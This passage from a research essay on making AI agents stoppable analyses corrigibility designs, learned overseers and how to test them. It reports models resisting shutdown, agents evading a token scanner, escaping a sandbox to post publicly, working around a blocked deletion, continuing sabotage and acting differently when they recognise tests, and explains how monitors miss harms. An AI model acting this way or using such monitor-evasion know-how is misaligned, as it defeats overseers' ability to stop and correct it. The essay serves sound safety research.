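Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, raises a related objection that very unlikely events can heavily influence the agent's choices. Suppose an hour of preparation loses the agent 1 point on a normal night but gains it 5 points if the run continues through the next day, which happens once in a thousand nights. Preparing loses almost 1 point on average. An agent that gives the two run lengths equal weight calculates an average gain of 2 points, so it prepares every night.

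The proposal also does little to protect milder stops. If an overseer blocks one command, the run can last just as long but achieve less, so the agent has the usual reason to look for a way around the block.

### Ranking the stop above the task

Instead of balancing a stop against the task, developers can rank it higher. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives, in this order:

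1. wait for the overseer's approval before acting;
2. keep the off-switch working;
3. say only true things;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

Each objective has its own score and a weight, from $\alpha_1$ for waiting down to $\alpha_5$ for the task. An agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so acting loses it $2\alpha_1$. If the task score always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the agent waits as long as

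$$2\alpha_1>2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5.$$

The right-hand side is the most the agent could gain from truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined by not waiting. It omits the second objective because waiting already keeps the switch working.

The ranked objectives don't include the overseer's accuracy either, so this agent defers however unreliable the overseer is. In the earlier example, an agent that was 99% sure of a good action would defer only to an overseer that erred less than 2% of the time. With ranked objectives, it also defers to one that errs 30% of the time. If the agent's confidence is justified, deferring to that overseer lowers the average result from 9.7 to about 6.9.

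Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar ranking through the theory of preferences. If an agent adds the value of obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. An agent that scores 100 for obeying will refuse to stop if refusing lets it finish work worth 101. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of task value can make up for disobeying it. An agent that followed this rule literally would give up a night's work to reduce its chance of disobeying by one in a billion, and it might never risk starting a helper.

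*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids infinite values by capping the task score. The paper extends its guarantee to agents that take many steps and start helpers, but one condition makes the extended guarantee hard to use. Let $\gamma$ be the value the agent places on its next step relative to the current one, and let $M$ be the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The theorem requires each safety objective to outweigh the objectives below it by a margin of more than $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The fourth objective's margin is less than its weight, $\alpha_4$, which is less than a quarter of $M$ because $M$ also includes the three larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a result three steps away at less than one seven-hundredth of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan a task with many steps.

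Developers must also measure each objective. For the third objective, the paper suggests existing tests of factual accuracy, but acknowledges that these work for short chats and need richer data for agents that run for hours. A truthfulness score also doesn't make an agent forthcoming, because it penalises false statements and an agent that never mentions the borrowed token can still get a full score.

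This design is demanding for a learned overseer, which must rule on every action quickly enough for the agent to do useful work, and whose approval determines whether the action goes ahead. The paper's guarantee of benefit, like Carey and Everitt's, also assumes that the overseer is vigilant.

### Scoring each action as though a stop could be refused

In Hudson's method, the developer gives the agent an option to refuse a stop without penalty, then changes the agent's score so that it never has a reason to use this option. The method can start from almost any goal, as long as the goal doesn't include avoiding changes for its own sake. It covers changes to the agent's goal as well as shutdown.

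Let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$ under the agent's original goal, calculated as if the agent refused any stop. The new score is $Q(a)$ if the agent refuses stops and $Q(a)+\delta$ if it accepts them, where $\delta$ is a small bonus. The agent maximises this score one step at a time, but it can still plan ahead because $Q(a)$ includes the action's long-term results.

Suppose the overseer is about to stop work worth 10, the agent can disable the off-switch but would lose 1 by doing so, and $\delta$ is 0.1.

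| Option | Score under the original goal | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally and refuse the stop | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the switch, with the setting on "refuse" | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, with the setting on "accept" | 9 | 9.1 |
| Work normally and accept the stop | 0 | 10.1 |

If the agent can refuse a stop order without penalty, disabling the switch wastes effort, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing. Hudson proves that, until the first stop order arrives, the agent performs as well as it would under its original goal. The bonus works even if the agent's estimate of $Q(a)$ is wrong, because the agent uses the same estimate to value both accepting and refusing.

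The method fails if the agent loses nothing by disabling the switch, since it then has no reason to avoid doing so. By the same formula, an agent has reason to remove the overseer if doing so speeds up the work. For example, if the overseer's monitoring program takes up memory that the slow report needs, closing that program raises $Q(a)$. A company would still have to keep the overseer out of the agent's reach.

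Hudson also says that the method only makes the agent obey a stop, and that any vigilance or caution must come from its original goal. Because the agent plans as though it could refuse every stop, it has no special reason to keep the old database intact in case someone stops it halfway. Hudson adds a penalty for creating helper programs that lack the same design, which requires the developer to know which actions create such programs.

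In one of Hudson's two gridworld experiments, the agent crossed tiles that could trigger authorised or unauthorised shutdown orders, and it could disable either kind. It was supposed to disable only the unauthorised ones. The transformed agent usually did so, while agents with a bonus for accepting updates, or with code forcing them to accept authorised updates, almost never did.

In the other experiment, an agent collected fruit and could receive a new policy of picking only ripe fruit. Hudson's method came closest to the intended behaviour. A large bonus for accepting the new policy also worked well, but agents trained this way often skipped ripe fruit to trigger the change. Neither experiment involved a language model.

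A company using this design with a learned overseer should authorise the overseer only to order stops. A mistaken stop loses some work, but an overseer that could also change the agent's goal might give it a harmful one, and the agent would accept it.

### Stopping because someone wants it to

In *Corrigibility*, a post that shares its title with Soares and colleagues' paper, Christiano (2017) gives an agent a simpler reason to accept a stop. The agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. When the overseer presses "off", the agent switches off because the overseer wants it off. It doesn't need a compensating reward or have to treat the press as evidence about some larger goal.

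Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need an accurate model of human values to accept a stop. It could misjudge which database matters most and still predict that a person who presses "off" wants the agent off and doesn't want it to lie. But an agent that pursues its overseer's long-term values could resist the overseer after a slight mistake about those values.

Christiano also expects small errors to shrink over time. Even an agent with a rough idea of people's preferences can predict that they would want that idea to be more accurate, so it has reason to help them correct it. Yudkowsky has objected that such predictions may seem easy only to humans. Christiano replies that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a deceptive plan, and that agents should get better at recognising deception as they become more capable.

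Christiano's argument mainly covers situations like those in training. He grants that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of learning, and suggests training agents on cases that people design to make them fail.

Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, so the agent would have no separate task to weigh against a stop. It would do its work because people asked for it, and would try to keep them able to find and fix its flaws. Unlike indifference, this goal gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. The main difficulty is defining the goal. A developer must specify whom the agent serves and when giving those people facts becomes manipulation, and there is no agreed formal measure of either.

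Christiano wrote about human preferences, and a person who presses "off" is expressing their own. It is less clear whose preference the agent should predict when a learned overseer orders the stop.

If the agent serves the overseer, the prediction is easy, but the agent also follows the overseer's other mistakes. For example, if the overseer ranked a fast report above an intact database, the agent would try to satisfy that ranking.

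If the agent serves the engineer instead, it could predict whether the engineer would want this particular run stopped. That prediction would depend on the overseer's accuracy. In the earlier example of a million sessions, only about 2.3% of stops were correct, so an agent confident in its plan could predict that the engineer would let it continue, and would usually be right. But an agent about to delete the wrong database would make the same prediction.

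The agent could instead ask whether the engineer wants it to obey the overseer's stops in general, including mistaken ones. The engineer almost certainly does, since the company installed the overseer for that purpose, and the agent needs very little knowledge of human values to predict this. Christiano's claim therefore still holds with a learned overseer if the agent follows a standing instruction to obey and doesn't judge each stop separately.

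Exceptions make it harder for the agent to predict what the engineer would want. The engineer wouldn't want the agent to obey a forged order, or to halt halfway through a change to a live database. If the agent has to work out such exceptions itself, it needs to know more about the engineer's values and has more chances to be wrong. A short written list of exceptions would avoid much of this problem.

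### Does shutdown need a special design?

Thorstad doubts that the case for these designs is as strong as their proponents suggest. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what would happen without a shutdown. Thorstad objects that this is the agent's preference before anyone has asked it to stop, and that the request may change it. For example, a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to.

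A shutdown request could change an agent's preferences by giving it evidence that continuing might be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to disobeying them. In that second case, one of Thornley's assumptions fails, because the agent is no longer indifferent between two outcomes that differ only in whether it interfered with the shutdown button to reach them.

Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may likewise honour them in new situations. If so, a company might be sacrificing performance to solve a problem that ordinary training mostly prevents.

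Thornley gives a partial reply in earlier work, where he argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to interfering with shutdown. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent is already inclined to ignore urgent warnings, a much worse fault than sometimes failing to do what people want.

Part of Thorstad's case is weaker when the overseer is a learned model. Thorstad treats a human request to stop as a credible sign of danger, but an order from an overseer whose stops are correct 2.3% of the time is a much weaker sign. An agent that stopped only because the order was evidence of danger would again be weighing the overseer's accuracy. An agent that stops out of respect for people's wishes avoids this problem, but developers still have to train that respect and check that it extends to orders from a model.

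The objection about performance also depends on the design. It is serious for Thornley's agents, which may give up valuable time. Hudson's method is meant to cause no loss of performance before the first stop, so a company that expects few stops would gain little performance by leaving it out.

### How each design copes with a bad overseer

None of these designs makes a bad overseer harmless. The table assumes that each one works as intended.

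| Design | Overseer stops the agent too often | Overseer misses harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Costly; helpers may keep running | Dangerous |
| Causal indifference | Costly | Dangerous |
| No preference over run length | Costly; the agent may work around blocks | Dangerous |
| Ranked objectives | Very costly, because every action needs approval | Less dangerous if the agent recognises irreversible harm |
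| Hudson's method | Costly | Dangerous |
| Agent serves the overseer | Costly | Dangerous; the agent may also adopt the overseer's mistakes |
| Agent serves the engineer | Costly, but the agent has reason to report the problem | Less dangerous if the agent recognises the harm |

False stops mostly waste work, but they are dangerous when stopping itself does damage. Ranked objectives offer some protection because the agent tries to avoid irreversible effects from the start. With the other designs, the developer has to make the agent cautious separately.

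Missed stops are more dangerous than unnecessary ones. Indifference, Thornley's proposal and Hudson's method remove an agent's reasons to resist a stop, but the agent still pursues its original goal until it is told to stop. If that goal is harmful and the overseer fails to detect the harm, the agent's willingness to stop doesn't help.

An agent that serves the engineer comes closest to making a bad overseer harmless. It would obey a mistaken stop and tell the engineer about it, and it would report a harmful action that the overseer had approved. But it can report only what it recognises as a problem, so it would report nothing if it and its overseer both thought the borrowed token was fine to use.

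## Testing the overseer and the agent together

A company can only find out how its own overseer and agent behave by testing them. The tests have to show that the overseer stops the runs it should and few others, and that the agent halts when ordered to.

False stops are the easiest of these to measure because harmless work is plentiful. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of false stops was measured on 10,000 actions, so the true rate is between about 0.3% and 0.5%. Its 17% rate of missed stops was measured on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%.

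### How many harmful cases a test needs

An overseer that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If it really misses a share $m$ of harmful cases, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

$$(1-m)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; m\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

So 52 harmful cases without a miss would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 6%. It takes about 300 such cases without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. One miss among the 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

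Harmful sessions arise far too slowly in ordinary work to provide enough test cases. If 100 sessions in a million are harmful, as in the earlier example, a company would need three million sessions to collect 300. Someone would also have to find them without the overseer's help, because the records don't distinguish the harmful sessions it missed from the harmless ones it allowed. Spot checks hardly help, because if the overseer catches 95 of the 100, a random sample of 10,000 from the nearly one million allowed sessions will most likely contain none of the five it missed.

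The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a developer writes ten scenarios and rewords each one 30 times. If the overseer always treats rewordings of the same scenario alike, those 300 cases provide only as much evidence as ten, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below 26%.

### What synthetic cases can replace

Real harm is rare, so developers write harmful test cases themselves or have a model generate them. A synthetic case is as good as a real one for proving that a fault exists. For example, if an overseer approves an invented command that deletes the customer database, the developer knows the overseer can make that mistake.

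Synthetic cases are also good for comparing two versions of an overseer, because both can judge the same cases. Suppose the new version catches eight cases that the old one missed and misses one that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so even a small set can show which is better.

Synthetic tests can't show how often a company's overseer will miss harm in real work. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, which may explain much of the gap, but a developer who had only the first figure would have been far too confident that the overseer would catch real overeager actions.

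A compromise is to build tests from real sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit in which some scenarios continued real sessions where a model had acted destructively or recklessly. To test an overseer, a developer could take the log of an ordinary overnight session and replace one harmless command with a harmful one. The overseer would then have to find the harmful command in a log as long and untidy as those it will monitor in use.

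Developers can also have an agent try to get past the overseer. In SHADE-Arena, a test that Anthropic uses, the agent is given a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, and is told to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4–5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. This rate understates how often the monitor misses completed harms, because it includes attempts in which the agent failed at the harmful task. If an agent completed the harmful task in 20% of attempts, a 5% success rate would mean that the monitor missed a quarter of the completed harms. Most of the successes came from a small number of the 24 tasks, so running the same tasks again would add little.

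### Who supplies the correct answer

Every test case needs a correct label, but people sometimes disagree about what it is. Even a few wrong labels make a low miss rate impossible to demonstrate. If reviewers label 300 cases harmful and 15 of them are harmless, a perfect overseer will allow those 15 and appear to miss 5%.

If reviewers disagree about what a command did, someone can run it in a sealed environment and check. If they disagree about whether the agent had permission, the owner of the database or token can tell them. If they agree on the facts but disagree about whether the harm justified stopping the agent, the company has to decide, preferably before anyone has seen the overseer's verdicts.

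The Opus 5 system card describes a case on which reviewers could easily disagree. The model had received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The user had written "clean up the batch" one turn earlier, and the model treated this as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. This broke the rule, so an overseer that exists to enforce it should have stopped the model, even if the user was happy with the result. A developer could label the case "stop" and separately record whether the user objected, which would help estimate how often such stops block actions that users wanted.

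Reviewers will still disagree about whether some cases are harmful, and the developer can report the overseer's miss rate with and without those cases. Suppose reviewers agree that 280 cases are harmful and can't agree on another 20. If the overseer misses six of the 280 and allows 12 of the 20, its miss rate is 2.1% without the disputed cases and 6% if they all count as harmful.

A model judge is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the overseer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The judge in the audit of Opus 5 was Mythos 5, another Anthropic model.

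If the judge makes the same mistakes as the overseer, the test will understate how often the overseer misses harmful actions. Suppose the overseer misses 50 of 300 harmful actions, and the judge mistakes 40 of those 50 for harmless. The test will then show 10 misses among 260 harmful actions, or 3.8%, when the true rate is 16.7%.

### A new agent needs a new test

Results for one agent may not hold for its successor. The UK AI Security Institute placed several Anthropic models partway through runs in which the model had already begun to undermine AI safety research, and measured how often each actively continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued in 1.7% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 13.6%. Opus 5, released the following month, continued in only 2 of 1,482 runs. Mythos 5's reasoning also didn't match its output in 15.6% of runs, compared with 1.6% for Opus 5, so an overseer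 that reads reasoning would have had much poorer evidence about Mythos 5 than about Opus 5.

An agent that misbehaves less can still raise the overseer's miss rate if its remaining misbehavior is harder to detect. Anthropic found that Opus 5 took reckless actions significantly less often than earlier models, but ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. Those constraints often concern permission, which is hardest for auto mode's classifier to judge.

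Suppose an old agent makes 80 reckless deletions and oversteps its permission 20 times. The overseer catches 95% of the deletions and half of the oversteps, so it misses 14 of the 100 harms. A new agent makes 20 reckless deletions but oversteps its permission as often as before. At the same catch rates, the overseer misses 11 of 40 harms, or about 28%. Total harm has fallen, but the miss rate measured with the old agent is too low for the new one.

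### When the agent recognises a test

The more often an agent recognises tests, the more its good behaviour in them misleads its overseer. Suppose an agent does harm in 2% of real runs and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.1% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, developers will measure a harm rate of about 0.5%. If it recognises 95%, they will measure about 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in real runs.

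Developers often look for this problem by counting how often the possibility of being in a test appears in a model's reasoning. The Institute found this in 9.8% of Opus 5's runs in one evaluation and 2.8% in another, and attributed the low rates mostly to new methods for making its tests realistic. But when the Institute gave Opus 5 pairs of real deployment data and synthetic copies, the model correctly distinguished them 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. The Institute concluded that it couldn't be confident that good behaviour in its tests represented behaviour in deployment.

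Models may also take a test into account without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

Anthropic describes an early version of Opus 5 that was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules charged the same receipt twice. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same moment, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced "maybe the grader is lenient", although the task included no mention of a grader. The model left the note out of its final report. The translation may be imperfect, but an overseer that read only the written reasoning would have predicted that the note would appear.

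It is harder to establish how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic judged the effect to be modest for Opus 4.8. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment on Opus 4.6 in which Anthropic suppressed one internal representation that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above Opus 4.5's but below Sonnet 4.5's. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, which suggests that the rise was not merely a result of disrupting the model's activity. Some of the model's good conduct in tests therefore probably depended on recognising them.

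thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicts that later Opus models will get better at recognising tests and mention it less. The Opus 5 results fit this, although the Institute's more realistic tests may account for the drop in mentions. The trend isn't uniform across Anthropic's models, since Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did.

### Do models obey a stop order?

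*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, reports the best-known experiment on whether a shutdown takes effect. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers had thirteen models solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they warned the model that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

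Those models had no instruction to put shutdown ahead of the maths. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% with an added instruction to comply even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

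Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording instead raised Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. The instruction's position may explain the difference, because the models obeyed it less when it was in the system prompt.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. Its researchers rebuilt Palisade's experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. They scored it more strictly than Palisade had, counting anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to save its work first.

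| What the model knew | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown came first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown came only after it had finished the task | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs each, though by the formula above the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

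A commenter on the post argued that this explanation misses the point, because the models had still reasoned that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and that reasoning is what worries people. In the commenter's view, an explicit instruction merely outweighed it, and developers can't write such an instruction for every situation. A team member replied that a tendency to finish one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is not evidence of the latter. The commenter answered that the narrow reasoning is enough to cause concern, because it applies to almost any task.

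Both sides accept that these models put an unfinished task ahead of a shutdown unless clearly told not to. They disagree about how widely a clear instruction will work. If ambiguity is the whole problem, one well-written standing instruction should mostly solve it. The commenter expects resistance to return in situations that whoever wrote the instruction didn't foresee. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and it found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own. A company therefore has to test the exact instructions, tools and tasks it will use.

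Thorstad adds that the experiment covers a single task in which continuing did no harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

### Inserting stop orders into recorded work

ShutdownMod (October 2026) uses more than one task. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop orders into recorded runs, and a model could respond by stopping, postponing or refusing. The table lists two separate results for Terminal-Bench because a model that didn't refuse may have postponed stopping.

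| Model | SWE-bench: didn't comply | SWE-chat: didn't comply | Terminal-Bench: didn't comply | Terminal-Bench: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 1.1% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
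| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 93.9% |

On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 never refused to stop or kept working, but in 6.1% of cases it didn't register a stop because its reply was empty, malformed, or lacked a valid stop command. Some of these replies may have expressed a decision to stop only in prose, which the software ignored. A shutdown controller that waited for the agent's confirmation would not have received it in these cases.

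The wording of the order strongly affected whether some models complied. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of orders that cited a production incident and 2.3% of those that said the task had been cancelled. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the model had received confirmation that the order was genuine. Most of those replies postponed the shutdown. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that Biyani and colleagues could classify by reason, the model accepted the order but chose "postpone" without asking for more time. Another scorer might count some of these replies as compliance.

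Fable 5 had no failures in 3,000 replies on Terminal-Bench. If those replies were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.1%. But they cover only 50 tasks, and if every reply to a given task had the same outcome, the bound would be about 6%. Biyani and colleagues also warn that observing no failures doesn't establish that the risk is zero.

Tests built from real sessions, such as SWE-chat, are harder to recognise. Two outside models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 95% for SWE-bench and 98% for Terminal-Bench, but 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% for transcripts from real deployments. The SWE-chat average was only 43% before the stop order arrived, so the order itself was a strong clue. The models under test are newer than both judges and may recognise tests more often.

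ShutdownMod blocks the model's task commands and records its reply, so it doesn't test whether a running process and its helpers end. An agent that persuaded its overseer not to order a stop would get a perfect score. The recorded runs are also mostly ordinary work, but an overseer's stops need to take effect when an agent is doing harm.

A company that tests the overseer and the agent separately and then combines the results can overestimate how many harmful runs they would halt together. If the overseer catches 83% of harmful runs and the agent stops 94% of the time when ordered to, together they appear to halt 78% of harmful runs. But the agent may stop less often in harmful runs, for example because the misunderstanding that led to the harm also makes it doubt the order. If it stops in only 70% of them, the true figure is 58%.

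A combined test also has to continue after the overseer objects, because a test that stopped there would count the block as a success even if the agent then got around it. In another run that Anthropic describes, a policy blocked an agent's attempt to delete rows from a production table, and the agent used a workaround without asking. Its internal activity suggested that it assumed the user had already approved, though nobody had.

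### Tests to run before deployment

A company could run the following tests in order, and start again from the first test whenever it changes the agent or the overseer. It could run any test that might do damage on a sealed copy of its systems.

1. Order a full shutdown while the agent has helper programs running and a task scheduled for later. Don't deploy if anything is still running, or can restart, when the controller has finished.
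2. Send genuine stop orders in several wordings, and plant forged ones in files the agent reads. Don't deploy if the agent obeys a forgery, or if it ignores a genuine order and the controller can't end the run without its cooperation.
3. Run the overseer on several thousand harmless sessions. Don't deploy if its false stops would cost more than the harm it is likely to avert.
4. Run the overseer on at least 300 harmful cases that aren't variations of one another. Don't deploy if the upper bound on the miss rate is higher than the company can accept, even if the measured rate is lower.
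5. Instruct the agent to do harm without getting caught, and let it keep trying after each block. Don't deploy if it completes a harm that the company couldn't undo.
6. Run the overseer on real work without letting it stop anything, while the existing safeguards stay in place. Don't deploy if it objects much more often than it did in the tests, until someone has found out why.

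## Keeping people as a check on the overseer

An overseer that passes its tests can still judge badly once it is in use, so a company will usually want people to check it. A person can approve each action, review the overseer's decisions to stop the agent, audit the runs it allowed to continue, or keep a separate shutdown control that the overseer can't override, and each of these roles catches different errors.

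| What the person does | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Can catch them before any damage | Can reverse them at once |
| Reviews stops | Never sees them | Can reverse them |
| Audits runs that continued | Can find them, usually after the damage | Never sees them |
| Holds an independent stop | Can cut the damage short, if something alerts them | Can't reverse them |

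If a company reviews only the cases where the overseer stopped an agent, its reviewers won't see the cases where the overseer should have stopped one but didn't. Every mistake they find will be a false stop, so they may conclude that the overseer is too strict. If they then loosen it, it will miss more stops, and the reviews won't show the increase.

### People and a classifier judge the same commands

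Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers also compared them with its auto mode classifier, before auto mode became the default in August 2026. A research vendor gave the testers coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the request's text was changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the two totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

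| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. People's rate fell as a session went on, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, doesn't report how often the classifier blocked the routine commands in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a handful, the 1,053 verdicts would be much weaker evidence than if each were on a different command.

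Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an independent study by Yan (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

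Yan's study used only 18 requests, each explaining its action in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but a coding agent's requests are much more like those in Anthropic's.

Many users also let agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in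 the script to run.

### Reviewing stops

Reviewing only the overseer's stops takes a person far less time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had adopted this arrangement after trouble with an internal model trained for long tasks. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sealed environment and then made the public submission. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, which then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran.

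OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews the session and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. A company deciding whether to rely on such a monitor should probably count that as a serious miss.

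OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It doesn't disclose how many situations it replayed, what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught, how often the monitor paused harmless sessions, or how often users let a paused session continue. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

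Leaving the decision to the user is risky because the user usually wants the work finished. For a second group in Yan's study, a model ran some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, along with three that the task required, but participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. For the overnight agent, this could be an on-call engineer from another team, who would need a way to find out what the agent's owner had authorised. Some stops can also be harder to reverse. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

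The reviewer also needs more than two options. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users either refuse a single action or rule out a whole approach. If the engineer refuses one command that uses the stray token, the agent may look for a different token. Ruling out borrowed credentials would prevent that.

OpenAI already had a monitor for its internal coding agents before the long-running model. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' reasoning, along with what they saw and did, across 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and people reviewed the more serious alerts within 30 minutes. That is quick for an investigation, but an agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 in that time. To prevent damage, an alert needs to pause the agent as well as notify a person.

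### Auditing the runs that continued

The most direct way to find missed stops is to review sessions the overseer allowed, but missed stops are so rare that a random sample will usually contain none. Auditors can improve their chances by starting with the allowed sessions that the overseer came closest to stopping. Suppose it missed five harmful sessions among a million, and three of them are in the 1% it came closest to stopping. Auditing that 1% could find all three, while a random sample of the same size would have about a 5% chance of including any of the five.

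This won't find the mistakes the overseer was confident about. To find those, auditors need leads from elsewhere, such as customer complaints, unexplained changes in the database, or reports from employees. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as behaviour they hadn't reported. This result is encouraging, but the test wasn't demanding, because employees mostly report problems that are easy to notice. Comparing alerts with employee reports also works only for a monitor that raises alerts after the fact, because when an overseer stops an agent before it does harm, employees have no harm to report.

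Auditors miss errors too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. If an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted errors and three stops that the overseer missed, the audited sessions probably contained about five missed stops. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier.

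### A stop the overseer can't cancel

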